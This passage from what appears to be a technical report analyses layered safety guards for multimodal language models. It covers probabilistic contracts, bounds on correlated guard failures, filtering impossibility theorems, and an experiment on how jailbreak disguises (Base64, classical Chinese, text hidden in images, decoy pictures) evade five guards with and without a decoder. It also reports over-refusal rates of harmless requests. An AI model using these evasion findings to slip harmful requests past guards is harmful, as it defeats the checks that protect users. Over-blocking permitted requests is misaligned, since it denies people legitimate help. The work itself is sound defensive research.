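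These rates do not transfer directly to the spider pipeline. Pinneri and Louizos had the guards judge models' answers, not users' requests. They counted a reversal if any of several paraphrases caused one, while a decoder produces only one restatement. The confidently unsafe group was probably also small, because the results were exactly 50, 60 and 75 percent. But the study shows that a faithful rewording can change a guard's verdict, so a guard's results on plain-text tests don't guarantee the same results on decoded text.

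Pinneri and Louizos then trained the guards to score paraphrases alike, which cut the average rate of reversals by 45 to 81 percent. But when they rewrote texts in styles absent from the training, such as legalese and pirate talk, the larger Granite Guardian model reversed 27 percent of its confidently safe verdicts, up from 19 percent before the training. A developer who wants to rely on a guard behind a decoder has to test the guard on that decoder's output, and again after changing the decoder.

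### Why adding a check differs from replacing the text

The guard can flag or pass each of the two texts, which gives four cases. The table shows what happens to a message in each case under four possible rules.

| Verdict on *d* | Verdict on *r* | Guard reads only *r* | Guard reads only *d* | Block if either is flagged | Block only if both are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
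| Pass | Flag | Blocked | Passes | Blocked | Passes |
| Flag | Pass | Passes | Blocked | Blocked | Passes |
| Flag | Flag | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

Let $P_d$ be the set of messages that pass when the guard reads only *d*, and $P_r$ the set that pass when it reads only *r*. If either verdict can block a message, the set that passes is

$$P_d \cap P_r \subseteq P_d.$$

Adding a veto can therefore only shrink the set of messages that reach the target model. The target model receives *x* itself however many checks there are, so its response to any message that still arrives stays the same. So the reguard cannot cause the system to answer a harmful message that it would otherwise have stopped, even if nobody has tested that message or the attacker knows about the reguard. It also cannot let through a harmless message that the first check blocked. An experiment is still needed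 to measure how much the reguard helps and hurts.

The argument assumes that the guard always gives the same verdict on the same text, and that a block is final. It does not cover the advisory guard of Huang and colleagues, whose warning changes the prompt. It also does not fully cover Anthropic's arrangement for Fable 5, in which a flagged request went to an older model. The older model might answer a harmful request that the newer one would refuse.

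No such inclusion is guaranteed when a developer puts a decoder in front of a guard that used to read *r*, because neither $P_r$ nor $P_d$ need contain the other. The guard now blocks the messages in the third row of the table, which is the purpose of the decoder, but it passes those in the second row. The change may therefore make the system safer or less safe, and the result can differ between guards. With the reguard, the inclusion does hold, because $P_d \cap P_r$ is also a subset of $P_r$.

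When a message includes an image, the reguard reads the typed text *t* followed by the transcription, whereas a text-only guard working alone would read only *t*. If a user types a request that the guard would flag and attaches a photograph of a long recipe, the reguard might pass the combined text because the request is only a small part of it. The pipeline could then let through a message that the guard alone would have stopped. To prevent this, the developer would need to run the guard on *t* as well.

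A developer worried about over-refusal might instead block a message only when the guard flags both texts. This sounds like a compromise between one check and two, but it blocks no more than the check on *d* alone, as the last column shows. The sets that pass are nested:

$$P_d \cap P_r \;\subseteq\; P_d \;\subseteq\; P_d \cup P_r.$$

With the same guard and target model, attack success cannot fall from left to right, and over-refusal cannot rise. Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions to this pattern in 22 sets of results and found none.

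### What a weaker filter cannot guarantee

The duty of the decoder to keep up with the target model has a counterpart in cryptography. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a theorem about filters that screen prompts for a more powerful model. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), has a similar main theorem. Its assumptions are these:

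- The filter runs significantly faster than the model. Its developers may query the model while training it, but the filter has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.
- Harmless prompts come from a source with enough variety that a filter cannot simply list them, and the filter must accept them with high probability.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that nobody can solve without a set amount of computation. Cryptographers have several candidates but no unconditional proof.

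Under these assumptions, for any such source of harmless prompts, there is a model and an efficient way of writing prompts that make it produce harmful output. No filter significantly faster than the model can tell these prompts from the harmless ones, so such a filter can block the harmful prompts only by blocking harmless ones about as often. The theorem holds for any definition of "harmful".

The theorem establishes only that such a model exists. In the 2025 version, Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a "contrived" way, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real attacks. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that the result should hold for any filter-based system, which goes further than the theorem. A fast filter might still work well for a particular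 model. The theorem rules out a guard contract that assumes nothing about the target model and guarantees that the guard will flag any input that would make that model produce harmful output.

It is less clear how the theorem applies to the spider pipeline, because the target model itself does the decoding. The recover step, decoder and guard together may use about as much computation as the target model, in which case the theorem's first assumption fails. Ball and colleagues warn that someone must then ensure that such a powerful filter is itself safe. In the spider pipeline, the guard relies on the target model to report the user's request faithfully. OpenAI's activation classifiers avoid the theorem in another way, because they have access to the model's internal computations.

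The 2025 version also covers models that cooperate with an attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical filter can then recognize the harmful prompts, even one more powerful than the model.

In another theorem, about output filters, Ball and colleagues assume that the harm of an answer depends on its long-term effects, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. They prove that, under this assumption, there are models whose harmful answers no efficient filter can distinguish from safe ones, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. They conclude that resources for safety "must match or exceed" those for capability. This is a reasonable policy for a developer who cannot rule out the worst case, but the theorems do not show that every real model needs that many resources for safety.

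### How far anyone can specify "harmful"

All the contracts above depend on a precise definition of *H*, but Huang and colleagues describe their equivalent of it as "unknown".

One approach is to define harmful requests by their results. Ball and colleagues say a filter should reject prompts that would lead the model to produce harmful output. *H* then depends on the target model, so a request in Old Norse is harmless if the model cannot read it. This definition fits the pipeline well, but someone must still specify which outputs are harmful.

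*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of rules. A syntactic rule concerns characters, such as a ban on any word from a fixed list, and a computer can check it with certainty. A semantic rule concerns meaning, such as a ban on instructions for illegal activities. Some semantic rules are precise but impossible to check in general. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavior, such as acting as a virus. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but note that detecting malicious software remains hard in practice.

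They also prove that a filter must allow every output or none if it has to treat coded harmful text as harmful whenever the reader might know the code, and the model can write in any code the user describes. Every possible output is then harmful text in some code, so a usable contract has to limit which codes it covers.

In other cases the definition itself is the difficulty. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the cryptographers behind the filter theorem, told Quanta Magazine that "human values seem to be a moving target". The same words can also be harmless or dangerous depending on where they come from. *Forward the invoices to this address* is an ordinary instruction from the owner of a mailbox, but an attack if a stranger has hidden it in a web page that the model reads. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that the danger of such planted instructions lies in "provenance and authority,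 not in the tokens". A guard that receives only *d* and *r* cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

Harm may also arise from a combination of requests. Glukhov and colleagues describe a user who wants ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and who asks for each of its functions in a separate, unrelated conversation. Each function has legitimate uses, so no single message belongs to *H*, and every component can meet its contract while the user assembles the program. A stricter contract could cover the requests together, because in contract theory a behavior can be a record of everything a user has asked. But the components in the table receive one message at a time.

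Researchers who measure attack success use a narrower definition. Zhang and colleagues took 100 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and had a language model judge the answers by written rules. An answer counts only if it is an unambiguous and more than minimal instance of the harmful behavior, and discussing the behavior does not count. Zhang and colleagues added a rule that repeating the request does not count either, because models often echo a disguised request without answering it. The judge's agreement with human labels was 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When a more lenient model judged the same answers, the ensemble attack success rate was 0 to 14 points higher, but the ranking of guard alone, guard with decoder, and guard with decoder and reguard stayed the same for all five guards.

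## How failure probabilities combine across layers

The contracts in the previous section require a component to meet its guarantee every time, which no real guard does. A developer who has tested a guard usually knows something weaker, for example that it flags 90 percent of a particular set of harmful requests. To work out what several such figures imply for a whole pipeline, the developer needs contracts that hold with a stated probability and rules for combining those probabilities.

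### Contracts that hold with a probability

Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, start from an ordinary saturated contract $(A, G)$. They mark some of the component's inputs as random and attach a probability distribution *P* to them. Let $\omega$ be one possible course of the random inputs, and let $M_\omega$ be the set of behaviors that the component *M* can display when those inputs follow $\omega$. Then *M* satisfies the contract with level $\beta$ if

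$$P\big(\{\omega : M_\omega \subseteq G\}\big) \ge \beta.$$

The remaining inputs may take any value, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

The contract, rather than the component, specifies the distribution. A manufacturer can therefore describe the expected operating conditions to a supplier and ask for a part that works in 90 percent of cases under those conditions. For a guard, the distribution is a mix of requests. Suppose a guard flags 98 percent of harmful requests in English and 40 percent of those in Latin. Its level is 0.98 if all the harmful requests are in English, but 0.69 if half of them are in Latin. A contract that gives a miss rate is therefore incomplete unless it also describes the test requests.

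Delahaye and Caillaud prove that if two components satisfy their contracts with levels $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the joined system satisfies the composed contract with level $\beta_1\beta_2$. The theorem requires that the two contracts share no random input and that neither component controls any of the other's random inputs. The composed contract then treats the two sets of random inputs as independent. A thermometer with an unsteady battery and a boiler with an unsteady gas supply might meet these conditions. The spider pipeline violates them because both runs of the guard read text from the same message, and the decoder produces the text the guard reads. An engineer can still compose the decoder's contract with the guard's if the guard's input is no longer treated as random, but the guard must then satisfy its contract on any text the decoder might produce.

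*Stochastic Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Cyber-Physical System Design Under Probabilistic Requirements* (2017) puts the probability inside the assumptions and guarantees themselves, so a guarantee could be that a room stays within 2 degrees of its target temperature with probability 0.99. *ScenicProver* (2025) also tracks confidence, which is how sure a tester can be that a stated probability is correct. If two independent test campaigns each establish a contract with 95 percent confidence, both contracts hold with at least 90 percent confidence (0.95 × 0.95). Multiplying the confidences requires only that the tests be independent, so the components themselves may still fail on the same inputs.

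### When every guarantee must hold

The check on the decoded text *d* stops a harmful message if the recover step transcribes the image properly, the decoder restates the request and the guard flags the restatement. This arrangement is a chain, in which every guarantee has to hold. Let $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ be the events that the three components do their duty. The chain rule of probability gives

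$$P(E_1 \cap E_2 \cap E_3) = P(E_1)\, P(E_2 \mid E_1)\, P(E_3 \mid E_1 \cap E_2).$$

The second factor is the decoder's success rate on messages that the recover step handled correctly, and the third is the guard's success rate on requests that both earlier steps handled correctly. The formula is exact even when the failures depend on one another, but using it requires measuring the later components with the earlier ones in place.

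Often a developer has only the separate success rates $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$. The chain fails if any component fails, and the probability of this is at most the sum of the separate failure rates. It follows that

$$P(E_1 \cap E_2 \cap E_3) \ge \max(0,\; p_1 + p_2 + p_3 - 2).$$

If a chain of $n$ components succeeds only when every component does, its success rate is at least the sum of the components' success rates minus $n-1$, or zero if that is negative. This is the Fréchet–Bonferroni bound, and the separate rates alone cannot guarantee a higher minimum. They also set a maximum, because the chain cannot succeed more often than its least reliable component.

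| Success rate of each of three components | Guaranteed minimum | If failures are independent | Possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.970 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.6 |

If three components in a chain each have a success rate of 0.9, each fails on ten of every 100 messages. In the worst case they fail on thirty different messages, and all three work on only 70. With a success rate of 0.6, each fails on 40 messages. Those 120 failures are enough to cover all 100 messages, so there may be no message on which all three components work. The chain does best when the components all fail on the same messages, because fewer messages are then affected.

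For components with high success rates, independence makes little difference in a short chain but matters more in a long one. An agent that takes 50 steps, each with a success rate of 0.99, completes all of them with probability 0.61 if failures are independent. Without independence, the guaranteed minimum is 0.5.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) separates the logical conditions for a chain from the probabilistic one. When agent A hands its work to agent B, four conditions suffice for a deterministic guarantee:

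- A's output has a type that B accepts.
- A's guarantee, together with a condition on the handoff, implies what B assumes.
- A's rules allow nothing that B's rules forbid.
- If A recovers from an error, the resulting state still satisfies B's assumption.

Multiplying the success rates requires a fifth condition, that after a successful handoff, A's success does not change B's chance of success. Two agents built on the same language model could easily violate this condition. The paper's goal is to certify a chain's reliability without assuming it. A later section describes agent systems in which software enforces such contracts.

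### When one working barrier is enough

In the spider pipeline as a whole, one working barrier is enough to prevent harm, whether it is either run of the guard or the target model's own refusal. Engineers call this arrangement redundancy. Let $m_i$ be the miss rate of barrier *i*, the share of harmful messages that it would let through by itself. If the misses are independent, the share that gets through all the barriers is the product $m_1 m_2 \cdots m_n$. Without independence, the separate rates guarantee only that

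$$P(\text{all miss}) \le \min(m_1, \ldots, m_n),$$

since any message that gets past every barrier gets past the best one.

A textbook by Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, gives an example with invented rates. A model refuses 60 percent of attacks of one kind, an input classifier stops 70 percent and an output filter stops 50 percent. If the layers fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 percent, of these attacks get past all three. If the misses overlap as much as possible, 30 percent get through, no better than with the input classifier alone. Darapaneni and colleagues also simulated 2,000 requests of each kind, and the results came within 1.5 percentage points of the formula. The simulation and the formula both assume independence, so their agreement confirms the arithmetic but not that real layers fail independently.

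Their example is more useful for showing which attacks a layer can detect. In an indirect injection, an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model retrieves. The model lets 80 percent of these attacks through. An input classifier reduces this only to 76 percent, because it never reads the retrieved document, and an output filter brings it to 42 percent. Handing untrusted documents to a separate model with no permissions cuts the figure to 4.2 percent. When a user requests a document they are not allowed to see, the request passes the model and both filters every time, and only access control on the documents stops it. A developer does not need to estimate any correlations to discover that only one control is effective against an attack.

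A harmless request has to pass every layer, so a false alarm at any one of them blocks it. In the example, the input and output filters together wrongly block 4.9 percent of harmless requests.

Darapaneni and colleagues warn that layers built from one model family may fail together, as may layers that cannot read the same language. Their example of the latter is Telugu, an Indian language, written in Latin letters. For two barriers, the phi coefficient $\varphi$ measures this overlap. It is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether each barrier misses a given message. The definition of correlation gives

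$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \varphi\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

When each barrier has a miss rate of 10 percent, this becomes $0.01 + 0.09\varphi$.

| $\varphi$ | Both barriers miss | Second barrier's miss rate on what the first lets through |
|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 0% |
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, more than five times as many harmful messages get through as under independence. The relative error from assuming independence grows as the barriers improve. If two barriers each miss 1 percent of harmful messages, both miss the same message 0.01 percent of the time under independence. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to 0.11 percent, about eleven times as much.

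The maximum $\varphi$ also depends on the miss rates. For rates of 10 and 30 percent, it is about 0.51. At that value, the weaker barrier misses everything that the stronger one misses and so adds no protection. A correlation of 0.5 therefore leaves a real benefit from redundancy when two barriers have equal miss rates, but almost none for these two.

With three barriers, the correlations between every pair are not enough to determine how often all three fail together. Suppose there are four equally common kinds of attack. All three barriers miss the first kind, and each of the other kinds gets past a different single barrier. Each barrier then misses half of all attacks and each pair misses a quarter, exactly as if the barriers were independent. If they were independent, one attack in eight would get past all three, but here one in four does. Evaluators therefore have to count the joint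 failures directly. A later section reports such measurements for real guards.

### Why a layer's own miss rate is the wrong number

The last column of the table shows what happens when a developer tests a barrier alone and then installs it behind another. Suppose 1,000 harmful messages arrive, each barrier has a miss rate of 10 percent, and $\varphi$ is 0.5. The first barrier lets 100 messages through. The developer expects the second to let through 10 of those, but it lets through 55. The second barrier would still miss only 10 percent of the original 1,000, but the first has already removed most of the messages that both barriers catch easily, leaving the difficult ones.

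The chain rule handles this as well:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses})\; P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}).$$

The probability that two barriers both miss a message is the first barrier's miss rate multiplied by the second barrier's miss rate on the messages the first missed. This second rate equals the second barrier's miss rate measured alone only when the two barriers' misses are independent. Replacing the first barrier can change the second rate even if the replacement has the same miss rate, because it may let through different messages.

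An earlier component, such as a decoder, may also change the form of the input. The guard then no longer receives users' original wording, so its miss rate on that wording applies to a different task.

Finally, a miss rate is an average over a set of test messages, but attackers choose what to send, so two pipelines with the same miss rate can carry very different risks. Suppose a pipeline lets through 1 percent of harmful test messages. If every message has an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times succeeds at least once with probability 63 percent. If all the failures instead come from one way of disguising requests, used in 1 percent of the test messages, an attacker who knows it succeeds on the first try.

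Delahaye and Caillaud's definition can accommodate an attacker if the message is treated as one of the inputs that may take any value. The distribution then covers only chance events, such as the random choice of words when a model writes. This standard is severe, because a single message that always obtains a harmful answer reduces the level to zero. A developer who finds it impractical can still test each layer within the stack, using attacks designed for the whole system, and repeat the tests after changing an earlier layer.

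### Three layers for an agent

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) apply the chain rule to agents, systems in which a language model plans and carries out actions. In their example, a caregiver tells a care-home robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well, bring water if needed, and not disturb anyone during rest periods. They argue that no single layer can certify that the robot acts safely, because the necessary information becomes available at three different times.

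Each of the robot's safety layers guarantees what the next one assumes. Before the robot observes anything, a user layer can check the plan against the caregiver's instruction and authority and the home's rules. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. Once sensor data is available, an operational layer can check that the robot is in conditions it is certified for. It blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. While the robot moves, a functional layer controls its speed, distance and force, and stops it when a resident steps into the corridor.

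The argument rests on three requirements, which Bensalem and colleagues call desiderata:

- Someone must certify that a plan is authorized before the robot carries it out, because physical actions are usually irreversible.
- A certificate about the surroundings must rest on observation. Without it, a designer could only assume that conditions are suitable or block nearly everything.
- A certificate about the robot's motion must rest on the actual motion, which does not exist until the robot moves.

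Bensalem and colleagues consider every way of merging two of the three layers. If one check before execution covers both the plan and the surroundings, it must either assess the surroundings without observing them or wait for sensor data and risk letting an unauthorized plan begin. If one check during execution covers both the surroundings and the motion, its assessment of the surroundings keeps changing with the motion, so the controller has no stable assumption to rely on. The checks on the plan and the motion happen at different times, so a component that merged them would still contain two stages. Bensalem and colleagues conclude that any design with fewer than three stages either violates a requirement or implicitly contains all three.

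The second half of that conclusion makes it hard to refute, because even a single program that checks the plan, then the surroundings, then the motion counts as three layers with hidden boundaries. The argument therefore supports checking at three moments. The case for building three separate components depends on the further point that outsiders can audit a layer, and estimate its success rate, only if they can see its boundaries. The first requirement also matters less for software agents whose actions can be undone, such as edits to a document with a saved history.

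As supporting evidence, they cite a benchmark on which none of sixteen agents scored above 60 percent for safety. The average score was 68.4 percent for content safety but 30.4 percent for behavioral safety. They acknowledge that this pattern is consistent with their argument but does not prove it.

Their numerical example assigns the layers success rates of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, loosely based on published results for similar components. The guaranteed minimum for the chain is then 0.77, and the product under independence is 0.787. If the user layer also filters out plans that would have caused trouble later, and this raises the later layers' success rates to 0.94 and 0.96 on the plans that reach them, the chain rule gives 0.857. A weak layer is hard to make up for. For example, if the operational layer drops to 0.75, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.62, and raising both other layers to 0.99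 raises it only to 0.73.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong. To improve the guaranteed minimum, it adds the probabilities that each pair of layers fails together, assumed to be 0.02 per pair, and arrives at 0.830. But the paper's exact value for the same rates is 0.826, and a guaranteed minimum cannot exceed the exact value. Adding all three pairs overcounts the cases in which all three layers fail, so the result is a maximum. Adding only two of the pairs gives a valid minimum of 0.81. The paper also presents 0.857 as exact, but the inputs are inconsistent. A rate of 0.94 for the operational layer on approved plans implies that the first two layers fail together in 4.3 percent of cases, not 2 percent.

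Bensalem and colleagues remark that assuming independence is merely pessimistic when several layers share one language model and tend to fail together. This is true of their chain, where overlapping failures affect fewer runs. But for redundant barriers, such as a guard and refusal training, the same assumption makes the system look safer than it is.

They consider safety training a useful complement to contracts, but doubt that it can provide certification. They prefer proofs without probabilities where possible, but argue that sampling in language models and noise in sensors rule these out for the whole system. Because running three checks in a row takes time, they limit the proposal to agents that have time to deliberate. They also concede that a layer could pass certification by blocking every action, and that no theory yet covers the resulting loss of usefulness.

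They admit considerable gaps. Nobody yet has a sound way to estimate the success rates, because each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps, and standard statistical guarantees assume independent samples. The uncertainty also grows with each layer, and updating the language model makes all the estimates obsolete. An ordinary contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails even slightly, so they propose contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation. That would require a measure of distance between meanings, which does not exist for language models. The user layer checks instructions from one human but not messages from other agents. For now, they describe their formulas as a "principled certification target rather than deployable certificates".

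### A guard that advises the model

The advisory guard of Huang and colleagues combines a chain with redundancy. After the guard flags a request, the target model must still respond safely to the warning to prevent harm. If the guard misses the request, the target model's refusal training may still stop it.

Huang and colleagues call the two probabilities in their contract recall, $1-\alpha$, for the guard and compliance, $1-\beta$, for the target model (so $\beta$ is now a failure rate, not a contract's level). Let *c* be the probability that the target model gives a harmful answer to a harmful request that the guard has missed. The share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer is then

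$$\alpha c \;\text{ with a blocking guard}, \qquad \alpha c + (1-\alpha)\beta \;\text{ with an advisory guard}.$$

The difference is at most $\beta$, so it satisfies their bound. GuardAdvisor, the guard they trained for this purpose, handled 86 percent of harmful test inputs correctly, so $\alpha$ was at most 14 percent on that test. If $\alpha$ were 14 percent, *c* 50 percent and $\beta$ 1 percent, a blocking guard would let through 7 percent of harmful requests and an advisory guard 7.9 percent. The bound applies only to the difference of 0.9 percentage points, so it doesn't limit the 7 percent that both designs let through.

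Huang and colleagues expect $\beta$ to be very small but do not measure it. When they compare answers with and without advice, they measure honesty and resistance to typos and similar noise on harmless prompts. They also argue that a warning with an explanation contains more information than a bare label, and that more information cannot make the best possible decision worse. This holds for an ideal decision-maker, but a real model may use the explanation poorly.

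Their other argument concerns the first tokens of a refusal. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. If the model scores the right token at least $\kappa$ higher than every other token, the probability of choosing a wrong one is at most $(V-1)e^{-\kappa}$, where *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a lead of 20 limits this probability to about 0.02 percent per token. With a lead of 10, the formula gives a number greater than 1, so it sets no limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations typically increase the lead, but do not report how large it is.

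A developer can make $\beta$ zero by forcing the model to produce a fixed refusal whenever the guard flags a request. The system then behaves exactly like one with a blocking guard, so it again refuses harmless requests that the guard flags by mistake, which the advisory design was meant to prevent. Forcing only the opening token, which Huang and colleagues suggest would be enough, does not guarantee a refusal, because a model can begin with "I cannot" and still go on to answer.

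They also give a formula for estimating $\beta$ from tests. If the share of unsafe responses in *N* independent tests is $\hat\beta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\beta \le \hat\beta + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

After 1,000 tests without an unsafe response, this puts $\beta$ below 4.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The result applies to the average over requests like those tested. Huang and colleagues state it for every individual input, which does not follow. A model might respond safely to 999 of 1,000 equally common kinds of flagged request and always give a harmful answer to the other kind. The average $\beta$ would be 0.1 percent, but it would be 100 percent for an attacker who found that kind.

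## What adding a decoder did to five different guards

Zhang and colleagues put the recover step and the decoder from the spider example in front of five existing guards to test whether the target models would answer fewer harmful requests. They did with some guards, but with Llama Guard 3, one of the two target models answered more harmful requests than when the guard worked alone.

### How the experiment worked

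Four of the guards, WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard, accept only text. The fifth, GuardReasoner-VL, also receives the image. The researchers tested every guard with two target models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion). In each case the target model also did the transcribing and decoding.

They disguised 100 harmful requests from HarmBench in eleven ways. Five are text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64 and a code-completion task (the CodeAttack described earlier). The other six put the request into an image, as a numbered list, a flowchart, pale grey text, partly covered text, a key phrase in large type, or a few questions scattered among harmless ones in a grid. The message typed with the image is usually a bland instruction.

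To measure over-refusal, they used OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. They took thirty prompts from each of its ten categories and sent each prompt once as text and once as an image.

Every configuration received the same 100 harmful requests, so the researchers could count how many changed outcome. With WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL, the two added steps stopped 13 requests that at least one attack had previously got answered, and let through 4 that no attack had previously got answered. If the steps made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and McNemar's test shows that a split at least this uneven would occur 4.9 percent of the time. The researchers made twenty such comparisons, ten for the decoder and ten for the reguard, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which lowers the threshold for statistical significance from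 5 percent to 0.25 percent.

The ensemble ASR of a single configuration also varied across three complete runs, typically by 3 or 4 points but by up to 8 on Qwen2.5-VL and 10 on InternVL3. The researchers then ran everything once more on 100 new requests with the same settings.

The experiment has other limits. Both targets are small open models, and larger ones may decode better or refuse more often. Some attacks are weaker than they could be. For instance, the model that wrote the classical Chinese translations declined to translate 26 of the 100 requests, so those messages contained a refusal instead of the disguised request. The researchers had also developed the decoder's instruction in pilot tests on the same benchmarks.

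### The same decoder with different guards

With no defense, the eleven attacks together got Qwen2.5-VL to answer 89 percent of the requests and InternVL3 to answer 94 percent. The table shows the ensemble ASR with each guard, alone and then behind the recover step and decoder.

| Guard | Qwen2.5-VL, guard alone | Qwen2.5-VL, with decoder | InternVL3, guard alone | InternVL3, with decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
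| WildGuard | 77% | 68% | 86% | 70% |
| Qwen3Guard | 75% | 68% | 83% | 76% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84% | 71% | 88% | 76% |
| ThinkGuard | 79% | 81% | 83% | 81% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66% | 78% | 82% | 81% |

On Qwen2.5-VL, Llama Guard 3 is the best of the five guards when used alone but the second worst behind the decoder. A developer who tested the guards separately, chose the best one and then added the decoder would have made the system less safe and ended up with the wrong guard for that pipeline. So even the weaker form of modularity fails in both respects.

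None of the ten decoder comparisons meets the corrected threshold, but five meet the ordinary 5 percent threshold. Four of these are improvements, for WildGuard and GuardReasoner-VL on both targets. The fifth is a deterioration, for Llama Guard 3 on Qwen2.5-VL, where the decoder stopped 5 requests and let through 17 others. The remaining five results are not good evidence that the decoder has no effect, because so few requests changed outcome that the test had only a 21 to 37 percent chance of detecting a decoder that fixed twice as many requests as it broke.

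On Qwen2.5-VL, the decoder raised Llama Guard 3's ensemble ASR by 12, 17 and 14 points in the three runs and lowered GuardReasoner-VL's by 13, 18 and 17. Both effects are larger than the drift between runs. WildGuard's ASR fell by 9 points in the main run, from 77 to 68 percent, but by only 1 and 4 points in the others, so the improvement may be partly due to chance. On the new requests, WildGuard improved by 14 points, while Llama Guard 3 got worse by only 4.

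But the difference between the two guards varies less than either guard's own result. The decoder's effect was worse with Llama Guard 3 than with WildGuard by 21, 18 and 18 points in the three runs, and by 18 on the new requests. On InternVL3, where Llama Guard 3 stayed about the same and WildGuard improved, the corresponding differences were 15, 24, 13 and 21 points. The size of the decoder's effect with any one guard is uncertain, but the effect clearly depends on which guard follows the decoder.

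### Giving the guard something to read

The recover step and decoder change both what information reaches the guard and how the text is worded. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues ran a five-arm experiment on the six image disguises. They changed only the text the guard received and counted its fixed refusals. The table gives the results for WildGuard on Qwen2.5-VL in the first four arms. The fifth adds the reguard.

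| Text that WildGuard received | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Typed message only | 9% | 0% |
| Raw transcription | 92% | 69% |
| Transcription, reworded but not decoded | 42% | 46% |
| Decoded text | 69% | 48% |

In the main experiment, WildGuard alone blocked none of the requests in five of the six image disguises. It blocked 52 percent in the sixth, the key phrase in large type, where the typed line still contained clues to the request. When the recover step put the content of the image into text, WildGuard detected most of the harmful requests.

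Surprisingly, the raw transcription worked better against attacks than the decoded text. Rewording the transcription reduced blocking by about 50 points, and decoding recovered only 27 of them. The transcription also contained about 80 percent of the original request's content words, compared with 40 percent for the decoded text and 25 percent for the reworded text. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would credit the decoder with part of a gain that came from the transcription.

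The transcription also led WildGuard to block 69 percent of the harmless requests, and decoding reduced this to 48 percent. For images, the decoder therefore helped this guard mainly by reducing the number of harmless requests it blocked. The next table shows how much each step changed the block rate of each of the five guards, in percentage points.

| Guard | Transcription: harmful requests | Transcription: harmless requests | Rewording: harmful requests | Decoding: harmful requests |
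|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | +84 | +69 | −51 | +27 |
| Qwen3Guard | +80 | +70 | −45 | +26 |
| ThinkGuard | +69 | +26 | −43 | +27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | +70 | +9 | −47 | +27 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | +17 | +28 | −42 | +25 |

GuardReasoner-VL gained the least from the transcription, as expected, since it already receives the image. Its result makes it unlikely that the transcription simply made every guard stricter. When the researchers repeated the experiment on InternVL3 with two guards, the transcription again added 70 points for Llama Guard 3 and 16 for GuardReasoner-VL. They could not separate the effects of rewording and decoding in that experiment, because InternVL3 copied the image text almost word for word when asked only to reword it.

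The increase in blocked harmless requests varies widely between guards. Llama Guard 3 gained 70 points against attacks and blocked 9 points more of the harmless requests, while Qwen3Guard gained 80 points and blocked 70 points more. All the guards received the same transcriptions, so the recover step cannot explain the difference. The clause that fails is the one requiring the guard itself to pass harmless requests. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had seemed to meet it for images only because they could not read the images.

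In the main experiment, the recover step and decoder together raised over-refusal for nine of the ten guard-target pairs. On Qwen2.5-VL, it rose from 48 to 62 percent with WildGuard and from 29 to 33 percent with Llama Guard 3. WildGuard's average combines a rise from 17 to 57 percent for harmless images, which the guard could now read, and a fall from 79 to 68 percent for harmless text, which the decoder restated in milder words.

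A mistake in an earlier round of tests shows how much the effect depends on what the guard already receives. The researchers had left each harmless request in the typed message as well as in the image, and the two steps appeared to lower WildGuard's over-refusal by about 8 points. After the researchers removed the typed copy, which the attacks also lacked, the same steps with the same decoder and guard raised over-refusal by about 14 points.

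A defense can also rely on the assumption that a message contains an image. ECSO, an earlier method, describes an image in words so that the target model can reconsider its answer without the picture, and it does nothing when there is no picture. *Decoy Images Amplify Caption-Mediated Defenses Against Encoded Jailbreaks* (2026) found that attaching an unrelated picture, even a blank white square, to a disguised request was enough to activate ECSO. In tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, two different pictures improved safety by roughly the same amount, but the rate of refused harmless requests depended on which picture was used.

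### Why the decoder made Llama Guard 3 worse

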